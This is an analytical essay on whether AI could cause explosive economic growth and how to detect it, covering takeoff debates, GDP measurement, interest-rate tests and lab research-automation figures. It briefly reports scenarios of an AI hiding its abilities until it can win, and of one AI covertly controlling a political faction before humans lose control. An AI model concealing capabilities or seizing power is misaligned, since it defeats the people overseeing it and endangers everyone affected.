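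The past mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for exceptions, times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Both rest on the ancient figures that Garfinkel distrusted. Even if those figures are right, the Industrial Revolution fits the pattern.

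Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, rejected the forecast in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI destroyed humanity within seconds. His main reason was that regulation, not technology, limits GDP. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but approvals took up the rest of the time. Open borders and more housing could raise output enormously, but the law forbids both. AI that builds houses would face the same rules, while an AI trying to seize control would ignore them. That AI might also have reason to hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win.

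Yudkowsky also thought the underlying progress would be abrupt. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 others instead of 0.999. This is the same line at c = 1, but progress need not change abruptly when it is crossed. A pile reacts quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second. If a generation of AI takes months to train, the same excess of 0.001 would hardly show for years.

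Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is very good at it, and that companies with trillions invested would have strong reason to sell the mediocre version. This is a good argument about technology, but it doesn't fully answer the point about permission. He conceded that he would expect an abrupt takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

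In a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simple case in which AI can replace human work completely, so total output is the sum of what people and AIs produce. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. The next table extends this to other rates of AI growth, with human output held constant.

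| AI output each year | Growth in the four years before the doubling year | Total rise over those four years |
|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | × 2.9 |
| × 3 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | × 2.0 |
| × 5 | 0.2%, 1%, 5%, 25% | × 1.3 |

Christiano's forecast is borderline if AI output triples each year, and it fails if output grows fivefold. In the fivefold case, the only clear warning in the growth figures is a single year of 25% growth. Christiano first put the chance of failure at 30%, then raised it to 40–50%, with most of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary. He gave less than a 10% chance to the kind of sudden jump Yudkowsky described. He expected the transition to be slower than this calculation suggests, because people and AIs produce more together than separately.

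He also noted that the result could depend on how one values AI research relative to other work, so the same events might pass the test on one measure of output and fail on another. Path dependence makes this problem worse, because the statisticians' own measure has no neutral set of weights to use instead.

### Losing control before the boom

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that we should watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could come years before growth picks up, because accelerating the world economy and gaining power over it require different things. AI has to be cheaper than human workers to replace them throughout the economy, but a single AI could control a political faction from behind the scenes even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Taking power can also be faster than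 expanding an economy, since factories take years to build and Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

The essay uses European colonialism as its historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and controlled the oceans, and it was fairly clear who would dominate the world. World growth didn't take off until around 1850, so someone who tracked only output would have missed the conquest. The essay warns against relying on this comparison. It also describes the reverse case, in which people lose control to one very expensive AI and output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Because the timing is uncertain in both directions, growth is a poor warning sign.

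### What other measures would show

Trammell suggests tracking energy use to measure how fast civilisation is using up the physical resources within its reach. A joule is the same in every year, so the total doesn't depend on tastes or on the order of events. Robots that multiplied without limit would cause an obvious break in the trend, even if spending had moved to string quartets, while a cure for cancer would barely affect it.

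Other proposals try to repair GDP. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025) presents a Stanford project's new measure of economic welfare, which adds the benefits of goods that GDP undervalues, especially free ones. Researchers ask people how much money they would accept to go without a product such as free software. The measure would then include the benefits of a free AI tutor. Trammell agrees that a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of new and free goods if tastes were homothetic, but it can't supply the missing common yardstick when they aren't.

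Broader welfare indices share that defect because they include real consumption. They can still grow at a considerably different rate from income. Jones and Klenow, who combined consumption with leisure, life expectancy and equality, found that welfare grew by an average of 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2.1%. Hulten and Nakamura argue that GDP measures the size of the economy, while measures of wellbeing track the extent of progress.

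Trammell and Jones start from a price that already reflects everything people care about: what they will pay to stay alive. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, they value a statistical life at $10 million. In theory, this value equals the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives divided by what an extra dollar is worth to them. An extra dollar loses value at a rate that can be read from interest rates, because people save until a dollar later is worth as much to them as a dollar now. So

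$$g_W = g_{VSL} + \rho - i$$

where g_W is the growth of lifetime satisfaction, g_VSL the growth of the value of a statistical life, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and i the interest rate. No price index is needed, and nor is any list of goods.

In the United States, the value of a statistical life rose by 6.0% a year in current dollars from 1940 to 2024. With ρ at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this implies that lifetime satisfaction grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Using a different estimate of the value of life, it grew fivefold. The conventional method, which calculates satisfaction from consumption using a fixed formula, shows it only about doubling. If the larger figures are right, new and better goods have improved people's lives far more than GDP reflects.

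The result depends heavily on the interest rate used, though. Each percentage point added to the rate lowers welfare growth by a point, and Trammell and Jones report that with a rate four points above that on Treasury bills, satisfaction would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the baseline, all the gains came before 1980, and satisfaction then fell by 0.5% a year. Part of that decline may come from joining two different data series. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, warns against comparing current government figures with the older estimates, and adds that people may have come to fear death more for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. We can't yet use this measure to tell whether Americans are better off than in 1980, so it isn't ready to be used to detect an AI boom.

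Some researchers measure what AI can do instead of measuring welfare. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate a much larger share. This measure captures the change even if regulation keeps businesses from using the AI. However, the list of tasks is fixed, so work that nobody did in 2022 has no weight.

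Applied to three of the futures above, the measures disagree about which one is the break with the past:

| | Robots multiply, but spending moves to new, slow-growing goods | Robots make unlimited amounts of today's goods only | Catastrophe with no boom beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | little change | surges | no warning |
| Energy use | surges | surges | no warning |
| GDP-B | rises with new and free goods | surges | no warning |
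| Value of a statistical life, adjusted | rises | little change | falls if people see it coming |
| Tasks AI could automate | rises | rises | warning, unless the AI hides its abilities |

*Against GDP as a metric* would replace the growth test with five questions about the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures come first, how varied the AIs are, how worried people are, how many projects are at the frontier, and how strange the world has become. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) would judge an economy by people's lasting ability to flourish. GDP would remain a partial signal, and gains in one dimension could not make up for critical losses in another. Neither proposal yields a number that could replace the 30% threshold.

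Trammell still sees one use for real GDP. If people divide their attention roughly as they divide their spending, its growth rate may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing. On that reading, growth of 30% a year would mean that the things people spend most on were changing ten times as fast as they do now.

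## Tests on present data: which path the economy is on

If growth were about to speed up, some economic series should change before total output does. As machines take over work, their owners should receive more of the economy's income, and computers and software should make up more of its capital. People who expect to be much richer should have less reason to save. William Nordhaus tested several such predictions in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He had circulated drafts since 2015, and the evidence in them mostly ends around then.

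### Nordhaus's tests and their 2026 readings

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. The quality of information capital, A, improves by a constant percentage each year. The outcome depends on σ, which here measures how easily information capital replaces labour. If σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100% and output becomes proportional to A times the amount of capital. Growth then keeps speeding up, as in the Type I explosion of the improving robots.

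In his example, quality improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share passes 80%. Growth becomes enormous after about 70 years.

He also checked whether spending was shifting towards the goods that improve fastest, which would speed up growth from the demand side. It was shifting slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

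*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates three of his six supply-side tests and adds others, for a total of twelve indicators. The readings below are from 1 July 2026.

| Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rising | No; it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
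| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity gains that the statistics miss | No | Dropped until the lab can add its own measure, GDP-B |

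The lab was right to drop the fourth test. In Nordhaus's equation, better machines produce more output each, so the number of machines per unit of output eventually falls. This ratio rises only if statisticians count a better machine as more capital, and even then only during the transition. The first test is also weaker than it looks, because in models that divide work into separate tasks, growth can accelerate without limit even when σ is below 1, if automation advances fast enough.

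The lab grades two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six, including output, TFP and labour productivity, as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The grades depend on an unusual baseline. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, holds it flat from 2010, and simulates the range that chance variation would produce today. A reading in the top fifth of that range is mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth is strong. Chance alone would put two or three of the twelve indicators in the top fifth, and six are there. But a series that keeps rising as it did before 2010 also scores well, and the lab describes both of its strong indicators, which are the same two trends that Nordhaus found, as continuing their historical trends.

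Nordhaus's date for capital's share of output to reach 80% hasn't moved much either. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts labour's share at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3% for capital. At the pace Nordhaus projected, 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2096. But a straight-line projection is a poor guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate, and labour's share can fall for reasons other than automation. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% in a year, far too quickly for automation to be the main cause.

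One test the lab added measures more directly how close machines are to making machines without human work. It traces each dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain and calculates the share that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. A share of 100% would mean no human work was involved. The share is flat or falling slightly. This is better evidence against an imminent robot economy than the GDP figures, because the share should rise before output does.

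### The test from interest rates

Financial markets offer a more forward-looking test. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them. Someone who will be rich in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who will be dead. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings. In the standard formula,

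$$r = \rho + \theta g + \delta$$

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives about 31%. The effect should reach even [assets with no direct connection to AI, such as Treasury bonds], as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out.

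Suppose investors think there is a probability p that, within T years, they will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. In either case, a bond that matures in T years would be worth nothing to them. Its price today therefore falls by the fraction p, and its annual yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Probability within the bond's life | Rise in yield, 10-year bond | Rise in yield, 30-year bond |
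|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The test is therefore good at detecting a widespread belief in imminent transformation but can easily miss a modest one. When Chow and colleagues first applied it, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

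Rates have risen since, but not by enough to change that conclusion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds, which it graded as neutral in June and as mild evidence in July. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that the ordinary ten-year Treasury rate rose by about one percentage point in the year to October. If the whole rise reflected beliefs about AI, it would correspond to an increase of about ten percentage points in p. But Baker reports that most observers attribute the rise to AI spending, which competes for savings now, regardless of beliefs about the 2030s. He suspects that investors expect tighter policy from the Federal Reserve. The ordinary rate also includes expected inflation, and consumer prices were rising by 3.8% a year in October.

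Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the logic, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones, people may want to save for the new ones, such as a cure for ageing that they expect in 2040. By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that want wealth for the strategic advantage it will bring once AI arrives, and finds that such expectations could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough.

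The five largest American technology companies have made a more visible bet, investing $380 billion in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022. Forecasters expect them to invest roughly double the 2025 figure in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That is a large jump for one sector, but it doesn't require explosive growth across the economy, and the companies could be wrong.

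### What is in the current growth figures

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that a full year of such quarters would produce; the economy grew by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. Growth has averaged 3.1% a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, so the economy grew by a little over 2% over the latest four quarters.

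US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, but by 2.4% over the whole year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Economists disagree about the cause of this recovery. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that businesses have entered a "harvest phase", in which years of reorganising around AI start to raise productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pattern across industries looks more like companies shedding surplus workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. Either explanation would produce a return to the long-run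 average, so the economy-wide total can't show which is right.

Data centre construction is easier to see. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. Estimates of how much this contributed to economic growth range from almost none of it to almost all of it, mainly because of imports. If an American company buys $1 million of chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so US GDP doesn't change.

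Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* contains both the lowest and the highest estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025, one from the bank Goldman Sachs and the other from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. For 2026, Federal Reserve economists give an estimate in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn gives one in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), and James Knightley of the bank ING gives another.

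| Period | Estimate | Share of US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | 92% | No |
| 2025 | Goldman Sachs | About zero | Yes |
| First quarter of 2026 | Federal Reserve economists | 35% (0.73 of 2.1 points) | Yes |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 50% | No |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Chinn | About zero | Yes |

So investment in AI accounts for about half of recent US growth before imports are subtracted, and between none and a third afterwards. Chinn's figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is domestic. The third quarter may also be unusual. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off growth, and they link the rush to import to a tariff due in December. Imports don't reduce growth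 for the world as a whole, because the chips count towards Taiwan's output, but world growth in 2026 is still forecast to be only about 3%.

Growth from building data centres is also weak evidence about what AI can do, because output includes construction spending whether or not the finished buildings prove useful. Some of the spending also displaces other projects. Baker reports that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since early 2025, and that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter after years of decline. Demand for chips is currently growing faster than production. The rise in computer prices runs against one sign of a singularity that Nordhaus listed in a draft, an ever faster fall in the price of capital goods.

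### Measurements inside the AI companies

AI that speeds up AI research is the feedback loop that matters most for extreme growth, and it would show up first in the companies that build AI. Several of these companies published measurements in autumn 2026.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks they received in October without help, up from 23% in March, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings.

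Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But a month later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

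These results are less contradictory than they look. If the 26% of research Claude led had taken no human time, and the researchers had moved to the remaining 74%, research would have gone at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, and less if computing power was also scarce. A company could easily miss a speed-up of that size in a noisy index of progress.

Davidson and colleagues' condition for runaway growth requires a total of 1, and the Anthropic figure would contribute 0.26 if AI had truly taken over 26% of software research everywhere. The rest could come from hardware research, where the share needed depends on β, a measure of how quickly ideas for better chips get harder to find. On their low estimate of 0.2, automating 15% of hardware research would supply the remaining 0.74. If β were 1, it would take 74%. AI's role in chip design therefore matters at least as much as the software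 figures that the companies publish.

To tell whether progress sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much faster research goes when models improve, and none of these numbers measures that. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could feasibly share all three.

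Computing capacity is growing fast, but its growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November, it separately estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expects that pace to slow too.

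### Why the total can stay ordinary

One industry can grow 2.5-fold a year while the whole economy grows 2% or 3%, because each industry contributes to total growth in proportion to its share of spending. If chips for AI were a constant 1% of spending, their growth would add roughly one percentage point to real GDP growth every year, however long the boom lasted. Total growth accelerates only if the share rises, as in Hanson's example of a small sector that takes over the economy, or if the chips make other industries more productive.

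There is already some sign of the software industry's influence on US productivity growth. In a forthcoming paper, Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio find that software producers make up only about 6% of the US nonfarm economy but account for more than 40% of the acceleration in its TFP growth since 2017.

An industry may also show unremarkable productivity growth until machines take over its last human task. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Ordinary growth figures are therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration, though they are no evidence for one.

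### The spread of forecasts

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy defined explosive growth as growth at least ten times the average of the past century, sustained for at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of it at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%, both assuming the development of AI that can do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu thought such AI was about 80% likely this century.

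Clancy and Besiroglu both thought explosive growth would probably require either complete automation or much faster automation. Clancy saw no reason to expect automation to speed up, because companies have had increasing incentives to automate for a century and growth has stayed at 2%. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required expensive changes around them, whereas general AI could take over many tasks at once. He added that more computing power could replace the engineers who used to design each machine.

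Besiroglu also argued that even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, automation could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred. Under the weak-link formula, if machines became unlimited at three quarters of tasks and everyone moved to the rest, output would rise by a factor of 4 to the power 1/(1 − σ). That factor is between 10 and 100 if σ is between about 0.4 and 0.7, which is within the range that studies of businesses have found. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it is about 7. The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed, since a sevenfold rise means growth of about 22% a year if it takes ten years and 4% a year if it takes fifty.

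Forecasters have recently moved their dates for highly capable AI much earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is a narrow basis given how much the companies' own measurements differ. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

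Official economic forecasts have changed little by comparison. In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time, which CSIS considers premature.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain how both kinds of forecast could be right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. OpenAI's results fit a pattern of uneven abilities, but the 25% for writing code doesn't fit this divide neatly, because code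 is usually easier to check than most work in the economy.

### What would separate the views

The AI Futures Project's forecast will be tested soonest. It will be wrong if people still choose and direct most research at the leading labs at the end of 2027 and no deliberate slowdown has occurred. If AI has replaced people in that role, Kapoor and colleagues could still be right about the economy, so we need other observations to decide between the two views.

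| Observation | Would favour fast growth | Would favour slow adoption | When it could be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in AI research productivity per point of capability | Above the 15% that sustains itself | Stays near 9% | With each new generation of models, if labs publish it |
| Automation of chip design and manufacturing | Rises as quickly as in software | Stays low | One to three years |
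| Ten-year real interest rate | Up several points without tighter monetary policy | Within its historical range | At any time |
| Capital's share of a dollar spent on electronics | Climbs towards 100% | Stays flat | A few years |
| Productivity outside the technology industry | Several points above average | Near average | One year to a decade |

The range in the last row is wide because growth normally varies from year to year. Suppose that productivity growth in any one year typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points. Economists would then need about one year of data to be reasonably sure that the average had risen by three points, and about nine years for a rise of one point. Explosive growth would therefore be obvious almost as soon as it began, but economists might not be able to confirm the modest acceleration that Jones and Tonetti project until the late 2030s.

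## The case for faster growth, and what a ceiling does to it

The best-known moral argument for faster growth, from the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), rests on compounding. After a century of 3% annual growth, people are 2.7 times as rich as they would have been at 2%.

### Cowen's argument from compounding

In his summary of the book for Cato Unbound (2019), Cowen starts from a problem that economists and philosophers share. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and there is no agreed way to weigh one group against the other. He thinks the problem goes away when the difference between outcomes is large enough. Life in Denmark today is better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930. If a much richer society is better, then so are the choices that lead to it, namely those that keep growth higher for a long time.

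Even a small difference in the growth rate matters over a long period. If the US economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been only as rich as Mexicans. Smith (2024), in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, repeats the exercise for the world since 1820 and finds that one point less growth would have left output per person at about $6,100 instead of $16,700. This understates the loss, because $6,100 reflects only one century of slower growth. After two centuries, output per person would have been about $2,300.

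Compounding also changes which policies look important. Making everyone 10% richer overnight would be a major achievement for any government. A reform that raised annual growth from 2% to 2.1% would hardly show in the statistics, but after 97 years it would have raised incomes by the same 10%, and the gain would keep growing.

All this matters only if the distant future counts. Economists usually discount future benefits by a few per cent a year. Cowen accepts that for money but not for people's well-being. At 5% a year, one life today would count for as much as 39 billion lives 500 years from now, which he finds absurd. To see how much depends on the rate, suppose that every doubling of income is worth the same to people. A permanent extra point of growth is then worth as much as multiplying everyone's income once by

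$$e^{0.01/\rho}$$

where ρ is the yearly discount rate on well-being. At 5%, the extra point is worth a one-off rise of 22%, which is a lot but leaves room for other aims. At 1% it is worth a 2.7-fold rise, and at 0.1% a 22,000-fold rise, which would outweigh almost anything else a government could do.

Cowen argues only for sustainable growth. He counts leisure and the environment as wealth, along with GDP, and would not violate absolute human rights for any amount of growth. He also concedes that a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. His strong case depends on valuing other things that wealth supports, such as creativity and discovery.

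Robin Hanson reviewed Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2018. He agreed with the book's main claims but doubted that they would persuade anyone who didn't already hold them. Most people, he noted, act as if they care little about the distant future, and he saw nothing inconsistent in that. Cowen also claims only some chance that growth can go on forever, and Hanson thought a society that directed all its policies towards that small chance would very probably regret it. He then asked what sacrifices Cowen's readers would accept. Laws that favoured the future might set twenty-year terms in Congress, make divorce harder and even let people sell themselves into slavery. Cowen replied that he had already endorsed much of Hanson's list, though not presidents for life.

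One of Hanson's objections is that a technology that speeds up population growth could raise total output without raising income per person. This matters for extreme growth because AI workers might be such a technology. If an economy doubled its output every year by doubling its number of digital workers, nobody in it would necessarily get richer, and the comparison between Denmark now and Denmark in 1930 would no longer apply.

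Cowen had ordinary growth in mind. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, recorded in September 2018, Wiblin suggested that a society might need enough growth to keep people hopeful, but that going from 4% to 8% might not make it any more stable. Cowen answered that the United States was growing at 2.7% during a boom, nowhere near fast enough to destabilize it. This is a good answer for growth of 2.7%, but we can't infer from it what he would have said about 30%.

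### When AI supplies the growth

If compounding makes growth so valuable, AI that raised growth tenfold would seem to be worth more than any policy Cowen considered. In a Cato Institute discussion of AI, an economist who had watched American growth slow from 3.5–4% to 2% over one career said economists would greet a revival with hallelujahs. Yet many people who welcome growth want to pause AI, which they see as the one exception to their support for technology.

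Some defenders of rapid AI development argue that this position can't last. They say AI able to do human work would raise growth by a factor of ten or more and would from then on produce most inventions and most gains in living standards, so stopping AI would stop nearly all growth. They compare a pause today to a pause in 1880 on electricity, which was one technology among many but which most later technologies needed.

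The arithmetic is right, but less follows from it than they suggest. If AI raised growth from 2% to 30%, it would supply 28 of the 30 points, or 93%. Without it, growth would go back to 2%, the rate people were praising before AI arrived. The argument gets stronger if ordinary growth is going to fade as population growth slows. Smith reports that Charles Jones sees AI scientists as the only way out of that slowdown. In that case, the alternative to AI would be close to stagnation, at least in the long run.

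The same defenders deny that the risk of human extinction makes AI unique. They grant that this risk is new, but argue that people have already seen the world they knew come to an end. Farming brought war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations, and it wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, whose members saw the tribe as the world. Today we see the human species as the world, and in future that may seem just as narrow, because most relationships, discoveries and joys could belong to digital minds. We are glad that our ancestors accepted the loss of their world for the sake of progress, and on this view we should accept the loss of ours too.

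But our ancestors mostly didn't accept it. The people who took up farming expected to feed themselves and their children. Most hunter-gatherers never took up farming, and the farmers outnumbered them and pushed them out. We are glad of the result partly because we descend from the farmers.

We also can't work out which belief to give up from consistency alone. Someone who concludes that AI and farming are alike could decide that AI is acceptable, or that farming was much worse overall than people think and that ordinary growth has also done harm that its supporters ignore. A supporter of growth can also consistently oppose a particular kind of growth. Most people favour growth because it makes lives better, and that reason no longer applies if the people die. Cowen's principle explicitly allows this exception, since he wants growth to be sustainable and puts human rights above it.

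The argument from continuity therefore needs two further assumptions. The first is that it doesn't matter who survives, so AIs would be adequate heirs even if they had killed everyone else. That would be false if AIs have no experiences, and many people would reject it even if AIs do have them. The second is that the speed of the change doesn't matter. Farming took thousands of years to spread, while growth of 30% a year would bring a comparable change within a working life.

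Hanson thinks that people's hostility to AI is partly prejudice against machine minds and partly fear of change, which is stronger because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. Many of the fears, such as inequality, surveillance and manipulative advertising, are about trends that would worry people even without AI. He allows that humanity may just have been lucky with change so far, and that a proposal to stop changing may deserve a hearing, but even then he doesn't see AI as the fundamental problem. He puts the chance of an AI suddenly improving itself and turning on its owners at well below 1%.

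This may be a fair account of why people fear change, but whether they are right to fear it depends on how large the change is. Hanson himself forecasts that the economy may one day double every week or two, which would give them far more reason for fear than anything in the past two centuries.

In an online vote on AI policy, Matthew Barnett was the most favourable to acceleration of everyone who had voted by then. He wants almost no regulation now, because he considers the risks of present systems no greater than those of smartphones. But he supports this only as a temporary policy. Once AI agents are much better, he would make developers liable for harm and let AIs own property and sign contracts.

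### How long growth can last

Cowen's argument depends mostly on growth compounding for centuries. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates a limit to such growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

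The limit comes sooner for energy. Do the Math, a physics blog, calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, humanity would need the entire output of the Sun after about 1,350 years. After another 1,100 years, it would need the output of all the stars in the galaxy. At 30% growth a year, energy use would reach the Sun's output in 117 years.

The next table shows how long the economy would take, at different growth rates, to reach two possible ceilings, one at 1,000 times today's output and one at Karnofsky's figure of one present-day world economy per atom.

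| Growth per year | Years to 1,000 times today's output | Years to 10⁷⁰ times today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,385 | 32,300 |
| 2% | 349 | 8,140 |
| 3% | 234 | 5,450 |
| 30% | 26 | 614 |
| 100% | 10 | 233 |

The usual objection is that value doesn't have to come from matter. Smith points out that growth often means using fewer resources, as when people find a better design for the same thing. This is a sound reply to the claim that growth must stop soon because the planet is finite, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky, whose calculation already allows for enormous increases in the value people get from each atom.

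Karnofsky takes up the objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021). Suppose that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he put ten times too many seconds into a year, an error that adds only 116 years at that growth rate.) Another 1,200 years of 2% growth would require each of those people to have a year 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky grants that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but he sees no reason to expect it beyond a trend that is only a couple of centuries old.

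Critics reply that well-being doesn't rise in proportion to income. Americans produce more than twice as much per person as Greeks, but few Greeks would accept a 50% chance of death for an American life. So an economy 10⁷⁰ times as large needn't contain experiences 10⁷⁰ times as good. The critics are right about GDP, which rises forever in Trammell's model of goods that become free. But Karnofsky assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable, so his ceiling applies to real improvement and not necessarily to GDP.

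But the critics' reply doesn't help the case for growth, because if people in the far future will be far richer but only somewhat happier, Cowen can't assume that compounding will make their gains outweigh everything else.

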